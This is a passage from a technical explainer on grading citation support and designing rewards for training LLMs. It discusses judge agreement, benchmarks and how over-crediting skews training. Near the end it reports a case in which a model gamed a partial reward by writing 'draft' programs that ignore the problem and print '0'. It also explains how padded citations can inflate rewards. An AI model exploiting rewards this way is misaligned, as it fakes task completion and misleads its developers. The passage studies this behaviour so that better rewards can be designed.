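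For 22 questions, the human judges did not see GPT-4o's labels, and they chose the same label as GPT-4o 56% of the time. For the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's label first, and agreement was 72%. The higher figure is weaker evidence of GPT-4o's accuracy, because seeing the label may have influenced the judges.

The table gives the percentage of all 6,742 judgments in the independent comparison that fell into each combination.

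| Human label | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 30.4% | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| Partial | 9.8% | 11.9% | 2.8% |
| None | 5.9% | 15.1% | 13.7% |

If the person and GPT-4o had assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions, they would have agreed about 34% of the time. In 83% of the disagreements, one of them had chosen "partial". GPT-4o gave the higher label in 70% of the disagreements. It labelled 40% of the sentences that people had marked "partial" as fully supported, which was over-crediting if the human labels were right.

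### What counts as the true label

But the human labels were often doubtful. Another human judge re-examined 537 of the disagreements from scratch, including some on questions where the original judges had seen GPT-4o's labels.

| | Matched GPT-4o | Matched the original judge | Matched neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge worked independently | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| Original judge saw GPT-4o's label | 52% | 37% | 11% |

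Someone choosing among the three labels at random would match the original judge a third of the time, so the two people agreed about as often as they would by chance. This applies only to sentences already in dispute, and people probably agree much more often on the rest.

Thakur and colleagues found that human graders and GPT-4o both made mistakes. The human graders overlooked supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage, and sometimes marked a claim as fully supported when the passage didn't support it at all, perhaps because they already believed the claim. GPT-4o sometimes missed unsupported information at the end of a sentence. It also confused related terms, such as "police" and "security specialists", and rated passages as partial support when they only shared a sentence's theme.

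Other cases are harder to call mistakes. One answer about the singer Taylor Swift stated that maturity had made her less naive and more discerning in her romantic choices. The cited passage included a quote describing her as less naive but nothing about her being more discerning. The human judge chose "none". GPT-4o chose "partial", which seems closer to the written definition.

If the new judge's labels were correct, and so was every label on which the original judge and GPT-4o agreed, GPT-4o would have been right about 78% of the time in the independent comparison and the original judge about 70%. But the new judge was also only one person, and in 18% of the re-examined cases from that comparison, the two people and GPT-4o gave three different labels.

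Whether GPT-4o looks lenient depends on the choice of judge. On average, it gave higher labels than the original judges. However, the new judge found full support in half of the re-examined sentences, while GPT-4o labelled about half of them partial and a few unsupported, so some of GPT-4o's labels were too strict by the new judge's standard. The 40% figure therefore includes both cases where GPT-4o gave too much credit and cases where the original judges missed support. A developer would need labels from several people to tell these cases apart.

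### Half credit at TREC 2025

TREC turns the labels into scores by giving 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Weighted precision averages these scores over the citations judged, and weighted recall averages them over all the sentences. Suppose an answer has one sentence with full support, one with partial support and one without a citation. Its weighted precision is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, and its weighted recall is (1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.5.

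As with other partial rewards, the average doesn't show how much of the support is full. An answer has a weighted precision of 0.5 if every citation gives partial support, or if half the citations give full support and half give none.

*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that NIST's judges and the model GPT-OSS 120B gave the submissions on 17 questions in 2025. The model scored nearly every submission higher than the human judges did, typically by about 0.13 in weighted precision, but the difference varied considerably between submissions.

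| Submission | Human judges | GPT-OSS 120B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| nugget-generation | 0.778 | 0.822 | 0.044 |
| gpt41 | 0.573 | 0.632 | 0.060 |
| hltcoe-gpt5.searcher | 0.412 | 0.680 | 0.268 |
| lg_nt_q4d12l3_c | 0.495 | 0.804 | 0.309 |

Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the model can reliably replace people in ranking submissions, and the two rankings correlate strongly. But the model ranked the last submission in the table well above gpt41, while people ranked it lower than gpt41. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct this difference in order. Given the results from 2024, some of the model's extra credit may also be for support that people overlooked.

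### Missing the fine detail

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested checkers on claims from seven datasets. Each claim has a yes-or-no label for whether the evidence supports it. One test set comes from the audit of search engines. Half of its claims have adequate support, so the published error counts convert directly into error rates.

| Checker | Unsupported claims passed | Supported claims rejected | J |
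|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, verdict only | 66% | 7% | 0.27 |
| GPT-4, reasoning before the verdict | 39% | 17% | 0.44 |
| FLAN-UL2, trained on AttributionBench | 16% | 20% | 0.64 |

GPT-4's judgments were stricter and more informative when it wrote out its reasoning, but a much smaller model with suitable training did better. When claims came from answers to questions written by specialists, the smaller model still accepted about half of the claims that lacked adequate support.

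Li and colleagues studied why checkers fail by examining 321 errors that GPT-3.5 made when it wrote out its reasoning. They attributed 66% of the errors to the model missing fine details, such as a name, date, number or logical connection. One claim was that a man had been an important party member but became a traitor. The evidence described him as a party leader who seemed to have fallen out of favour with the regime. GPT-3.5 treated falling out of favour as treason and accepted the claim.

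Another 26.8% of the errors arose because the annotators had read whole webpages, while the model received only extracts. Some of these may not be errors, since the extract alone may not have justified the human label.

The researchers also prompted GPT-3.5 to break the claim down and check every factual detail. Accuracy improved only slightly, because these stricter prompts mostly replaced wrong acceptances with wrong rejections. The yes-or-no labels don't show how many of the wrongly accepted claims had partial support.

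### Removing one fact from the evidence

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested partial support directly in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*. They started from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as pairs of things linked by a relation, such as a film and its director. For each question, they took the facts that establish the answer and had ChatGPT write them up as cited text. They created partial support by deleting some of the necessary facts before ChatGPT wrote the text, contradictory evidence by replacing the answer with another of the same type, and irrelevant evidence by choosing unrelated facts.

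In one example of partial support, the answer is that Heath Ledger plays Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You*. The passage lists Ledger among the film's stars but doesn't give his role.

Among models not trained on the benchmark, GPT-4 was the best at recognising partial support, but its F1 for that label was only 0.46, or 0.52 when its prompt included examples. Its F1 for full support was 0.77 without examples and 0.79 with them. Hu and colleagues found that models often labelled partial support as full, and suggested that shared keywords misled them. The film passage names both the actor and the film, so a checker can easily overlook the missing link to the character.

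GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 still overestimated support when answers were split into separate facts. In 200 cases of partial support, people rated 58% of the individual facts as supported by the evidence, while GPT-4 rated 84% as supported and GPT-3.5 rated 93%. Checking each part of a claim therefore helps only if the checker judges the parts accurately.

Judging whether several citations together support a claim was also difficult. With examples in its prompt, GPT-4 had an overall F1 of 0.75 when one citation was enough to establish the answer. Its F1 fell to 0.49 when it had to follow a chain of facts across citations, for example when one source names a book's author and another gives the author's birthplace.

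Training on the benchmark raised every model's F1 for partial support above 0.90. But one of these models, Vicuna-13B, scored 0.92 on the benchmark and only 0.24 on 215 human-labelled examples from ALCE. A little further training on ALCE examples raised the latter score only to 0.36. The model may have learned to recognise the benchmark's artificial deletions rather than partial support in general.

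These models are all old, and newer ones probably detect more of the missing details. More recent results show that judges can also detect a problem with the evidence and still give the wrong verdict.

### One-sided verdicts on mixed evidence

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested four recent models on claims with evidence on both sides, like the library passage with two dates. The models could answer that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts or is insufficient. On 150 claims that a fact-checking dataset labels as conflicting, they answered "supports" or "refutes" 21.3% to 48.0% of the time.

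The prompt listed situations that call for a verdict of "conflicting", gave three worked examples and told the models not to give a one-sided verdict in such cases. When a neutral prompt only named the four options, the rate of one-sided verdicts rose to between 59.3% and 64.4%. The detailed instructions therefore helped a great deal, but the models still made many errors.

The rates above combine "supports" and "refutes" verdicts, but only the "supports" verdicts give a claim too much credit. One "refutes" error involved the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about prolonged use of N95 masks by patients with lung disease. A panel of three older models returned "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96. Because models can be this confident when they are wrong, a confidence threshold would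 not reliably catch such errors.

To find out whether the models had detected the conflict, Xu gave them the same claims and evidence in a new conversation and asked whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, with quotes for each. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. They reported a conflict in only 7.5% and 11.6%, respectively, of the claims they had correctly judged one-sided. The other two models often failed to identify conflicts they had reported earlier, so this test can't settle the question for them.

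These results show that two of the models could recognise most of the conflicts they had ignored. They may not have recognised them while choosing a verdict, since the new question directed attention to the conflict. Xu also had the models list the evidence on each side before giving a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra then gave 27 one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims, and for 18 of them its list included evidence against the verdict.

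The models also gave one-sided verdicts when the evidence was insufficient, at roughly similar rates. They seem to underuse both labels that don't take a side. As at TREC, the exact rates depend on human labels, and nobody has independently confirmed which of these claims have conflicting evidence.

### Rejecting passages that only repeat a claim

A passage can contain every part of a claim without supporting it. For example, a fact-checking article might begin, "A widely shared post claims that Mayor Okafor reopened the Harbour Street library in May 2019. We investigated." This passage reports the claim but doesn't confirm it.

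Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) designed *CoVer*, a checker based on GPT-4o, to reject such passages. It works in three stages:

1. It organises each piece of evidence into text and labelled fields, such as its source or the answer it proposes.
2. It judges whether each piece supports or refutes the claim, rates its quality, and combines the results into a provisional verdict.
3. If the provisional verdict is "supported", it checks the supporting evidence again.

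The final check rejects evidence that only quotes a claim or rumour, comes from a headline or the opening of a fact-check, or is related to the claim but doesn't establish it. It also rejects evidence whose subject, time, answer or scope differs from the claim's. It would therefore reject the fact-checker's opening and the swimming-pool passage.

The researchers measured accuracy with and without this check. They also repeated the comparison with the evidence as plain text, skipping the first stage.

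| Test | Organised evidence: with check | Organised evidence: without check | Plain text: with check | Plain text: without check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContraNote Prioritization | 88.5% | 68.5% | 76.9% | 79.4% |
| FEVER | 93.4% | 88.5% | 82.4% | 86.5% |
| ConflictBank | 73.5% | 70.0% | 68.8% | 69.3% |
| CONFACT-HumC | 88.4% | 85.8% | 88.4% | 82.7% |
| CONFACT-ModC | 89.4% | 88.4% | 89.4% | 86.3% |
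| ContraNote Conflict | 86.0% | 85.5% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| ECON | 77.5% | 77.5% | 45.5% | 59.5% |

With organised evidence, the check raised accuracy on six of the seven tests and made no difference on ECON. The 20-point gain on ContraNote Prioritization is the least typical. The task in that test is to choose which note deserves priority among notes people wrote to add context to posts on the social network X, so it measures more than whether a source supports a claim. The 4.9-point gain on FEVER, a standard test of claims against Wikipedia, better indicates how much the check helps.

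With plain text, the check lowered accuracy on four of the tests, with a drop of 14 points on ECON. The check can only change "supported" to "refuted", so in those tests it must have rejected more well-supported claims than unsupported ones. Zhang and colleagues don't isolate the reason, but the check may need the labelled fields to tell which answer a piece of evidence is about.

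## Training models to cite evidence that is sufficient and not padded

When developers train a policy to cite better evidence, the reward has to measure whether the evidence is sufficient (it establishes the whole claim) and necessary (every part of it contributes). For the claim "Mayor Okafor reopened the Harbour Street library in May 2019", a citation that leaves out the date is insufficient, and one that adds a paragraph about parking is padded.

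### Why rewarding sufficiency alone leads to padding

Suppose a grader gives 1 if the cited text establishes the claim and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose also that there is a 70% chance that the supporting sentence is sentence 12 of a long page, a 20% chance that it is sentence 13, and a 9% chance that it is elsewhere on the page. Citing sentence 12 then scores 0.70 on average, citing both sentences scores 0.90, and citing the whole page scores 0.99. Extra text can't lower the reward unless it contradicts the claim, so training favours citing the whole page. The reader then has to search the page for the evidence, which a citation is supposed to make unnecessary.

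### Removing the cited sentences, then keeping only those

*SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang et al., 2025) tests whether cited evidence is sufficient and not padded, without human labels or a separate judge. It takes a statement the model has already written and recalculates the statement's probability under the same model, given different parts of the source text. Let s be the statement, C all the sentences the model was given, and E the cited ones.

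1. Remove the cited sentences and measure how far the probability falls. This is the test of necessity: drop = ln p(s | C) − ln p(s | C without E).
2. Keep only the cited sentences and measure how well the probability holds. This is the test of sufficiency: hold = ln p(s | E) − ln p(s | C).
3. Add the two results. The term ln p(s | C) cancels, leaving

reward = ln p(s | E) − ln p(s | C without E).

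Suppose the source text has four sentences:

1. "Mayor Okafor reopened the Harbour Street library after two years of repairs."
2. "The reopening took place in May 2019."
3. "The café next door sells soup."
4. "The Harbour Street library lends tools as well as books."

The table uses invented probabilities for the claim about the mayor. Real ones would be much smaller, but only their ratios matter. Given all four sentences, the probability is 0.40.

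| Cited sentences | Probability from the citation alone | Probability from the rest | Drop | Hold | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 1.61 | −2.30 | −0.69 |
| 1, 2 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 3.69 | 0 | 3.69 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 3.69 | 0 | 3.69 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.40 | 0.002 | 5.30 | 0 | 5.30 |

The reward clearly separates the incomplete citation from the complete one, but it doesn't penalise the sentence about soup, because that sentence changes neither probability. The method removes all the cited sentences together, so it tests whether they are necessary as a group, not individually.

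Citing the fourth sentence raises the reward even though it doesn't support the claim, because it names the library and removing it makes the statement harder to guess. Extra citations also raise the reward when a source repeats itself. If another sentence also stated the whole claim, the probability would stay high after sentences 1 and 2 were removed, so the policy would have to cite every repetition to get the full reward.

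Removing the cited sentences one at a time would show that the sentence about soup is padding, because the probability would stay at 0.40 without it. This test requires an extra calculation for each sentence. It also fails when two cited sentences each establish the whole claim, because removing either one changes nothing and both look unnecessary.

The reward also measures what leads the model to write a statement, which can differ from the evidence that shows the statement is true. If the model had learned the reopening date in earlier training, sentence 1 alone might keep the probability near 0.40. The sufficiency test would then give too much credit to a citation that doesn't contain the date.

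### Padding in SelfCite's own example

Chuang and colleagues list the rewards for four possible citations for one statement in a summary of a government report. Sentences 302, 303 and 306 are all needed to support it.

| Cited sentences | Needed sentences missing | Unneeded sentences cited | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 302, 303, 306 | 0 | 0 | 0.578 |
| 303, 305, 306 | 1 | 1 | 0.547 |
| 303, 304, 308, 310, 311 | 2 | 4 | 0.461 |
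| 303, 309, 311 | 2 | 2 | 0.375 |

The correct citation scores highest. The last two citations omit the same needed sentences, but the one with more padding scores higher. One example can't show how often this happens, but the formula would produce this result if the extra sentences were on the right topic.

### Controlling the length separately

The researchers use the reward in two ways and control citation length differently in each. In the first, the model generates ten candidate citations for each statement, and the program keeps the one with the highest reward. The program excludes citations longer than 384 tokens unless they are a single sentence.

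In the second, they train the model on pairs of responses with the same statements but different citations, labelling the selected citations as better than the original ones. The selected citations tend to be slightly longer, so the model could learn simply to cite more. To prevent this, they use what they call length balancing, adding random nearby sentences to the worse citations, or removing some, until both versions cite the same number of sentences.

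The study tested these choices on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. GPT-4o judged citation recall (how fully the citations support each statement) and precision (whether each citation is relevant). The lengths are averages over all five datasets in the study's benchmark.

| Method | Recall | Precision | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.8 | 77.9 | 83.5 |
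| Select the longest citation | 66.5 | 73.6 | 139.8 |
| Select by drop alone | 65.6 | 78.1 | 92.9 |
| Select by hold alone | 66.2 | 78.1 | 93.4 |
| Select by the sum | 67.2 | 81.0 | 93.4 |
| Select by the sum, no length limit | 67.9 | 79.3 | 121.9 |
| Train with length balancing | 69.4 | 82.3 | 105.7 |
| Train without length balancing | 64.4 | 62.9 | 152.9 |

Selecting by sufficiency alone didn't produce longer citations than selecting by the sum, probably partly because of the length limit and partly because the original model had already learned to cite short passages. Controlling length mattered much more in training, which gives a policy more room to change. Without length balancing, citations grew by 83% and precision fell by 15 points. Recall was also lower than with balancing, so the longer citations weren't more complete.

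Length balancing only delayed the problem. The version in the table was trained on 2,000 examples. With 8,000 examples, the average citation grew to 195.2 tokens and precision fell to 75.3. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the model drifted too far from the data and overfitted to its biases.

Across the whole benchmark, training raised the citation F1 from 73.8 to 77.9, and selecting among the trained model's citations raised it to 79.1. Anthropic's commercial citation service scored 81.3 with a much larger model. SelfCite considerably improved a small model's citations, but their brevity appears to have come more from the length controls than from the necessity test.

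### The citation reward in DR Tulu

DR Tulu is a research agent that searches for sources and writes long reports with citations. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained it mainly with rubrics, but also gave it a reward for citations. A language-model judge reads each claim with all its cited text joined together and gives two scores:

- Support is 1 for full, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none.
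- Relevance is 1 if the cited text is relevant to the claim and 0 if it isn't.

If a claim has no citation, its relevance score is 1. Its support score is 0 if the judge decides the claim needs a citation, and 1 if it doesn't. Each claim's score is the F1 of the two, with support as recall and relevance as precision.

The citation reward is 0.6 times the average F1 plus 0.4 times a format score, which is the share of cited source labels that match a source the agent retrieved.

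Suppose a response makes three claims about the library, and all its source labels are valid.

| Claim | Support | Relevance | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mayor reopened the library in May 2019 (the source gives all of this) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The repairs took two years and cost £3 million (the source omits the cost) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Visits doubled in the first year (no citation) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

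The average F1 is 0.56, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.56 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.73. Finding a source that also gave the cost would raise the reward only to 0.80. A partly supported claim gets two-thirds of the credit, not half, because the cited text also counts as fully relevant. If all three claims cited real but irrelevant sources, the response would still get 0.4 for its format.

The reward has no penalty for padding. The judge scores the relevance of the cited passages as one joined text, so adding nine irrelevant passages to one good passage can leave the relevance score at 1. Padding the response itself also raises the reward, as it does when a grader scores the share of correct sentences. Three more sentences that need no citation, such as "The library matters to many residents", would each have an F1 of 1, raising the average to 0.78 and the reward to 0.87.

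DR Tulu's rubrics could counteract some of this, because a language model adds new criteria during training when it detects undesirable behaviour. Shao and colleagues give the example of an agent that copies retrieved text word for word to make its citations look precise.

Over the full course of reinforcement learning, citation precision on a test of questions about scientific literature rose from 65.3 to 90.5, and recall rose from 51.6 to 71.6. To measure the effect of the citation reward, the researchers continued training the model from step 650 for another 650 steps, once with the reward and once without it. The average score on four benchmarks was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it.

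This suggests the reward was unnecessary in the later phase, and the main training run also used it only for the first 650 steps. But both versions in the comparison had already trained with it, so the experiment doesn't show whether the early improvement depended on it. The results are also overall scores, and only some of the benchmarks assess citations, so they might not show a modest change in citation quality.

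### When "most" counts as all

*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adapts DR Tulu's citation reward to train another research agent of the same size. Its judge prompt defines a statement as fully supported when "Most information in the statement is supported by or extracted from the snippet", with the added instruction that the matching parts should be almost identical. A statement is partially supported when more than half of its content has support, but a small portion is missing from the snippet or contradicts it.

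The definitions of full and partial support overlap. If a source confirms that the mayor reopened the library but omits the date, it supports two of the claim's three parts. The judge can choose full support because the source confirms "most" of the information, or partial support because it confirms more than half with a small portion missing. A judge that chooses full support over-credits the claim even though it has followed its instructions. The same overlap could apply to a source that gives a different date.

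Counting the claim's partial support as full support raises its F1 from 0.67 to 1, but has little effect on the total reward. The citation reward makes up 20% of the total, and 60% of the citation reward comes from the average F1. If every claim in a report had partial support, calling them all fully supported would add 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.33, or about 0.04, to a total reward that can't exceed 1. But GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so even a small difference can affect training when the responses are otherwise similar.

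The format score in this version also encourages the agent to cite more sources, because part of it rises with the number of different valid sources, up to six. All else equal, going from one source to six adds 0.067 to the citation reward. In a response with three claims, that is as much as the agent would gain by improving one claim from partial to full support. A report that needs only one authoritative source therefore scores lower than the same report with five more valid sources.

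In Zhu and colleagues' comparison on the scientific-literature test, their agent had a citation precision of 91.5 and a recall of 72.2, against 88.6 and 73.7 for DR Tulu. Its citations were about as good by these measures, with less than a tenth as many GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. A lenient definition of full support might explain the slightly lower recall, but the two agents also differed in their training questions, rubrics and judges. The study's ablations changed how the researchers built the rubrics but not the citation reward, so the effect of the word "most" remains untested.

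### Subtracting points for unneeded citations

*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) discourages padding more directly, by penalising it in an agent that answers questions by combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. A judge with a list of the facts needed for each answer scores the agent's citations for coverage and redundancy. Coverage depends on how many of the needed facts appear in the citations, and vague references don't count. The redundancy score reflects both citations that repeat another citation and citations that support none of the needed facts.

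| Share of citations that are redundant or irrelevant | Severity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Under 25% | 1 | 0.25 |
| 25–50% | 2 | 0.5 |
| Over 50% | 3 | 1 |

The researchers introduced the penalty specifically to stop the agent from citing every document it retrieves. Before combining the scores, they standardise each one within the group of responses to the same question, as GRPO does with a single score. The combined advantage is

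2 × answer score + 3 × coverage − 1 × redundancy.

Suppose four responses give the same correct answer, which requires two facts. The standardised answer score is then 0 for all of them.

| Response | Coverage | Penalty | Combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the two needed passages | 1 | 0 | +3.58 |
| Cites all ten retrieved passages | 1 | 1 | +1.27 |
| Cites only the first needed passage | 0.5 | 0 | −2.42 |
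| Cites only the second needed passage | 0.5 | 0 | −2.42 |

Training would encourage the focused citation most, but it would still encourage the padded one and discourage both incomplete ones. This ranking makes sense if missing evidence is worse than extra reading. But the penalty only works when the responses differ in redundancy. If all four cited ten passages, their standardised redundancy scores would all be 0, and nothing would push the policy towards shorter citations.

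The redundancy scale is also hard to apply to short lists. In the prompt, severity 1 means both one or two problematic citations and under 25% of the total. One unneeded citation out of three fits the first description but is 33% of the total, which corresponds to severity 2. The prompt's final instructions are for the judge to use the percentage. Zhang and colleagues' main experiments vary the reward for declining to answer, so they don't measure how much the redundancy penalty improves citations.

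The method also requires a list of the facts needed to answer each question. Some question-answering datasets include these lists, but a developer training an agent to write open-ended reports would have to create them.

### Rating citations by the edits they need

A grader can judge padding without such a list if it sees everything the model retrieved. In *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), annotators read a response with all the retrieved passages and mark how they would correct its citations. They can delete a citation that is misleading, substandard or redundant, or add one to supply missing evidence, refine the support or provide a more credible source. They then rate each statement's citations from 1 to 5.

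This can detect faults that a support label misses. In the paper's example, a film script supports a statement about inertia, but a physics book would be a better source. A grader that reads only the cited script would give the citation full credit.

The annotators assessed 1,200 responses from four language models. They left the citation unchanged in 67.8% of their decisions, identified missing evidence in 11.3%, and marked a citation as redundant in 4.5%. Padding was therefore less common than missing evidence, but these models had not been trained with the kind of reward that encourages padding.

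An automatic version has a language model propose the edits, then calculates the rating from the share of each type:

rating = b + Σ (weight of edit type × share of edits of that type).

The weights and the constant b come from fitting the formula to human ratings. Suppose b is 5 and the weights are 0 for keeping a citation, −2 for deleting a redundant one, and −4 for adding a missing one. A statement with two good citations and one redundant one scores 5 − 2/3, or 4.33. A statement with two good citations but missing a needed third scores 5 − 4/3, or 3.67. These weights are invented, but the fitted weights also penalised additions more heavily than deletions.

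The final version averages this rating with one the language model gives directly. On 1,000 responses, its scores correlated at 0.67 with the human ratings. The best older measure, which asks GPT-4o how fully the citations support each statement, reached 0.53.

That older measure comes from the benchmark used to test SelfCite, whose precision measure had a correlation of −0.04 with the human ratings of whole responses. The precision measure may still measure relevance correctly, since the human ratings also cover missing evidence and credibility. But the low correlation is a reason to put less weight on SelfCite's precision gains than on its recall gains.

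Xu and colleagues also applied the proposed edits repeatedly, and the citations' ratings rose. Because the same automatic system proposed the edits and rated the results, the increase is weak evidence that people would find the citations better. Xu and colleagues left training a policy on these ratings to future work.

Such training could also bring back over-crediting in another form. CiteEval gives credit to a partly supporting citation when the model retrieved nothing better, since the citation still helps a reader check part of the claim. If no retrieved passage gives the date of the library's reopening, the annotator has no better source to add than the passage about the mayor, so citing that passage could earn a high rating even though part of the claim remains unsupported. Training on that rating would do little to teach a policy to search for the date or remove it from the claim.

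## What over-crediting does to a model in training

Training can only encourage responses that the policy produces, and early on the policy produces many more partly correct responses than wholly correct ones. Suppose a policy answers the cinema question with only the time in 30% of its responses, gives the complete answer in 1%, and is wrong in 69%. A group of eight responses then has a 94% chance of including at least one partly correct response but only an 8% chance of including a complete one. Most groups therefore contain a partly correct response that the reward model could over-credit, but no complete response to compare it with.

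### How strongly training pushes each response

Shang and colleagues analyse a simplified policy with one prompt and a fixed set of possible responses. Each response has a logit, a raw score that determines how likely it is relative to the others. In the simplest case, where the responses have nothing in common, training changes each logit at a rate of

probability of the response × (its reward − the policy's average reward).

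The complete response always earns 1 and wrong ones earn 0. If the time-only response also earns 1, the average reward is 0.30 + 0.01 = 0.31, and the push on that response is 0.30 × (1 − 0.31) = 0.207. The table compares three possible rewards for the time-only response.

| Reward for the partly correct response | Average reward | Push on the partly correct response | Push on the complete response |
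|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.207 | 0.0069 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.102 | 0.0084 |
| 0 | 0.01 | −0.003 | 0.0099 |

If the partly correct response gets full credit, training pushes the model toward it 30 times as strongly as toward the complete one. With half credit, the push is still 12 times as strong, because the difference in the two responses' probabilities outweighs the difference in their rewards.

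A response with a positive push can still become less likely, since other logits may be rising faster. To become more likely, its push has to exceed the probability-weighted average push. If there are 69 wrong responses, each with a probability of 1%, that average is 0.060 in the first row, 0.030 in the second and −0.001 in the third. The complete response therefore becomes less likely at first in the first two rows, and more likely only in the third, where the partly correct response earns nothing.

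When both responses earn a reward of 1, the complete one never becomes as common as the partly correct one in this model. Training reinforces the more common response more strongly until the policy produces only those two responses. The average reward is then 1, so the updates fall to zero.

The same grading error does little damage if the policy starts out giving the complete response much more often than the partly correct one. Suppose the rates are 60% and 5%. If both responses earn 1, the pushes are 0.21 and 0.0175, so training mostly reinforces the complete response.

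### How a middling reward can stall training

With half credit, the policy can eventually shift from the partly correct response to the complete one, but this may take a long time. Suppose 99.9% of responses are partly correct and 0.1% are complete. The average reward is then 0.5005, and the push on the complete response is 0.001 × 0.4995, or about 0.0005. That is roughly a two-hundredth of the push that made the partly correct response dominant.

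Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long. They compare training that gives a middling response its true, middling reward with training that gives it the lowest reward. For any length of time T, if the best response is rare enough at the start, training with the true reward takes at least T longer to get close to the maximum reward.

The theorem applies to a policy with one prompt, unrelated responses and exact updates in very small steps. It assumes one best response, one middling response, and others that all earn the same reward of zero or less. The initial policy must also give the middling response at least about 89% of the time and the best one less than 1.4% of the time. The cinema policy gives wrong responses 69% of the time, so it is outside these limits.

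Simulations suggest the effect doesn't depend on such an extreme start. The researchers gave the middling response an initial probability of 50% and the best one 5%, 10% or 15%, with rewards of 0.8 and 1 respectively. Training stalled on the middling response in each case, and it stalled for longer when the best response was rarer at the start. When the middling response earned −1 instead, the policy moved directly to the best one.

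The guaranteed slowdown is smaller in relative terms than "arbitrarily long" may suggest. If p is the best response's initial probability, training time is at least a constant times p^(−14/13) with the middling reward and at most another constant times p^(−1) without it. The ratio of these bounds grows as p^(−1/13), so it doubles only when p shrinks by a factor of about 8,000. The actual ratio of training times could be larger.

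The assumption that responses are unrelated also matters. A complete answer to the cinema question includes the partly correct one, so learning to calculate the time should make both more likely. In the general version of the rule, a push on one response also moves other responses in proportion to their similarity to it. If the similarity between the two responses is 0.5, where 1 means identical, the total push on the complete response is 0.110 when the partly correct one earns 1 and 0.008 when it earns 0. Crediting the partly correct response therefore helps the complete one here, although the partly correct response still gets a stronger push (0.210). Shang and colleagues show that when the best and middling responses are extremely similar, the middling reward may be necessary for the policy to reach the best response.

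### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

The push rule implies that some grading errors matter much more than others. Shang and colleagues sort them by their effect on training.

| Error in the reward | Effect |
|---|---|
| A poor response scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy can learn the poor response |
| A poor response gets a middling reward and is more common than the best one | Harmful: training can stall on the poor response |
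| A response other than the best gets the wrong reward, but one below the policy's initial average | Usually benign: training discourages the response anyway |
| A response gets the wrong reward, but the policy almost never produces it | Benign for a limited period of training |
| A middling response gets a low reward and is more common than the best one | Beneficial: the policy can reach the best response sooner |

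A partly correct response that scores exactly as high as a complete one falls between the first two rows. The policy has no incentive to move from the partly correct response to the complete one. The last row means that a strict grader can train a policy faster than an accurate grader can. If the time-only response is worth half a point to the user, a grader that gives it 0 is wrong, but that error can keep the policy from stalling.

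Over-crediting a rare response is safe only for a while, because training can make the response common. In the theorem behind the fourth row, the initial probability below which a response is rare enough to be safe shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

The researchers also used this theory to predict which reward models would train better policies. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, using a separate reward model as the standard of quality. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted the results poorly. One reward model that ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly made Llama-3.2-1B much worse, while the least accurate of the 13, at 77.8%, improved it.

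A revised measure does not count a ranking error if the worse response still scores below the policy's average reward. It ranked those two reward models correctly, at 85.0% and 86.4%, and usually predicted training results better. But its correlation with those results stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so the theory explains only part of what makes a reward model good for training.

### When partial reward helped and when it didn't

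Shang and colleagues tested the theory on real language models in the two-constraint experiments mentioned earlier, which compared partial with all-or-nothing reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 4,000 prompts, adding the same two instructions to each.

In one experiment, the response had to start with a verb, and each word had to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. The model was already much better at the first instruction when training began, and with partial reward it learned only that one. With all-or-nothing reward, it learned both in about half the runs and neither in the rest, because success depended on the model producing enough fully correct responses by chance.

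In another experiment, the model had to include exactly 13 numbers and put each word on a new line. It initially had similar success with each instruction, and both kinds of reward worked well. The researchers found the same contrast between unequal and equal initial success with two other small models.

Partial reward was sometimes the better choice even when the starting success rates were unequal. When the model had to start with a verb and count from 10 to 50 while printing only multiples of 7, partial reward taught it both instructions quickly, while all-or-nothing reward failed. The researchers say such failures often happen when the policy almost never follows both instructions at the start. They selected pairs of instructions that showed representative behaviour, so the experiments don't measure how often each outcome occurs. They do show that a developer can't choose between the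 two kinds of reward from the starting success rates alone.

### A small reward for programs that run

Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostics*, describe a policy that exploited a partial reward. They were training Qwen3-4B to write programs in Lua, a language it knew poorly. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed all the tests and 0.2 if it ran without an error but produced the wrong output. The partial reward had a reasonable aim, since a program has to run before it can be correct.

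The policy learned to collect the 0.2. In the responses the researchers inspected, it often called its answer a "draft" and wrote a program that ignored the problem, for example by printing only "0". The reward for programs that ran rose faster during training than the reward for correct ones. The table shows the share of test problems that each model solved, with no credit for programs that merely ran.

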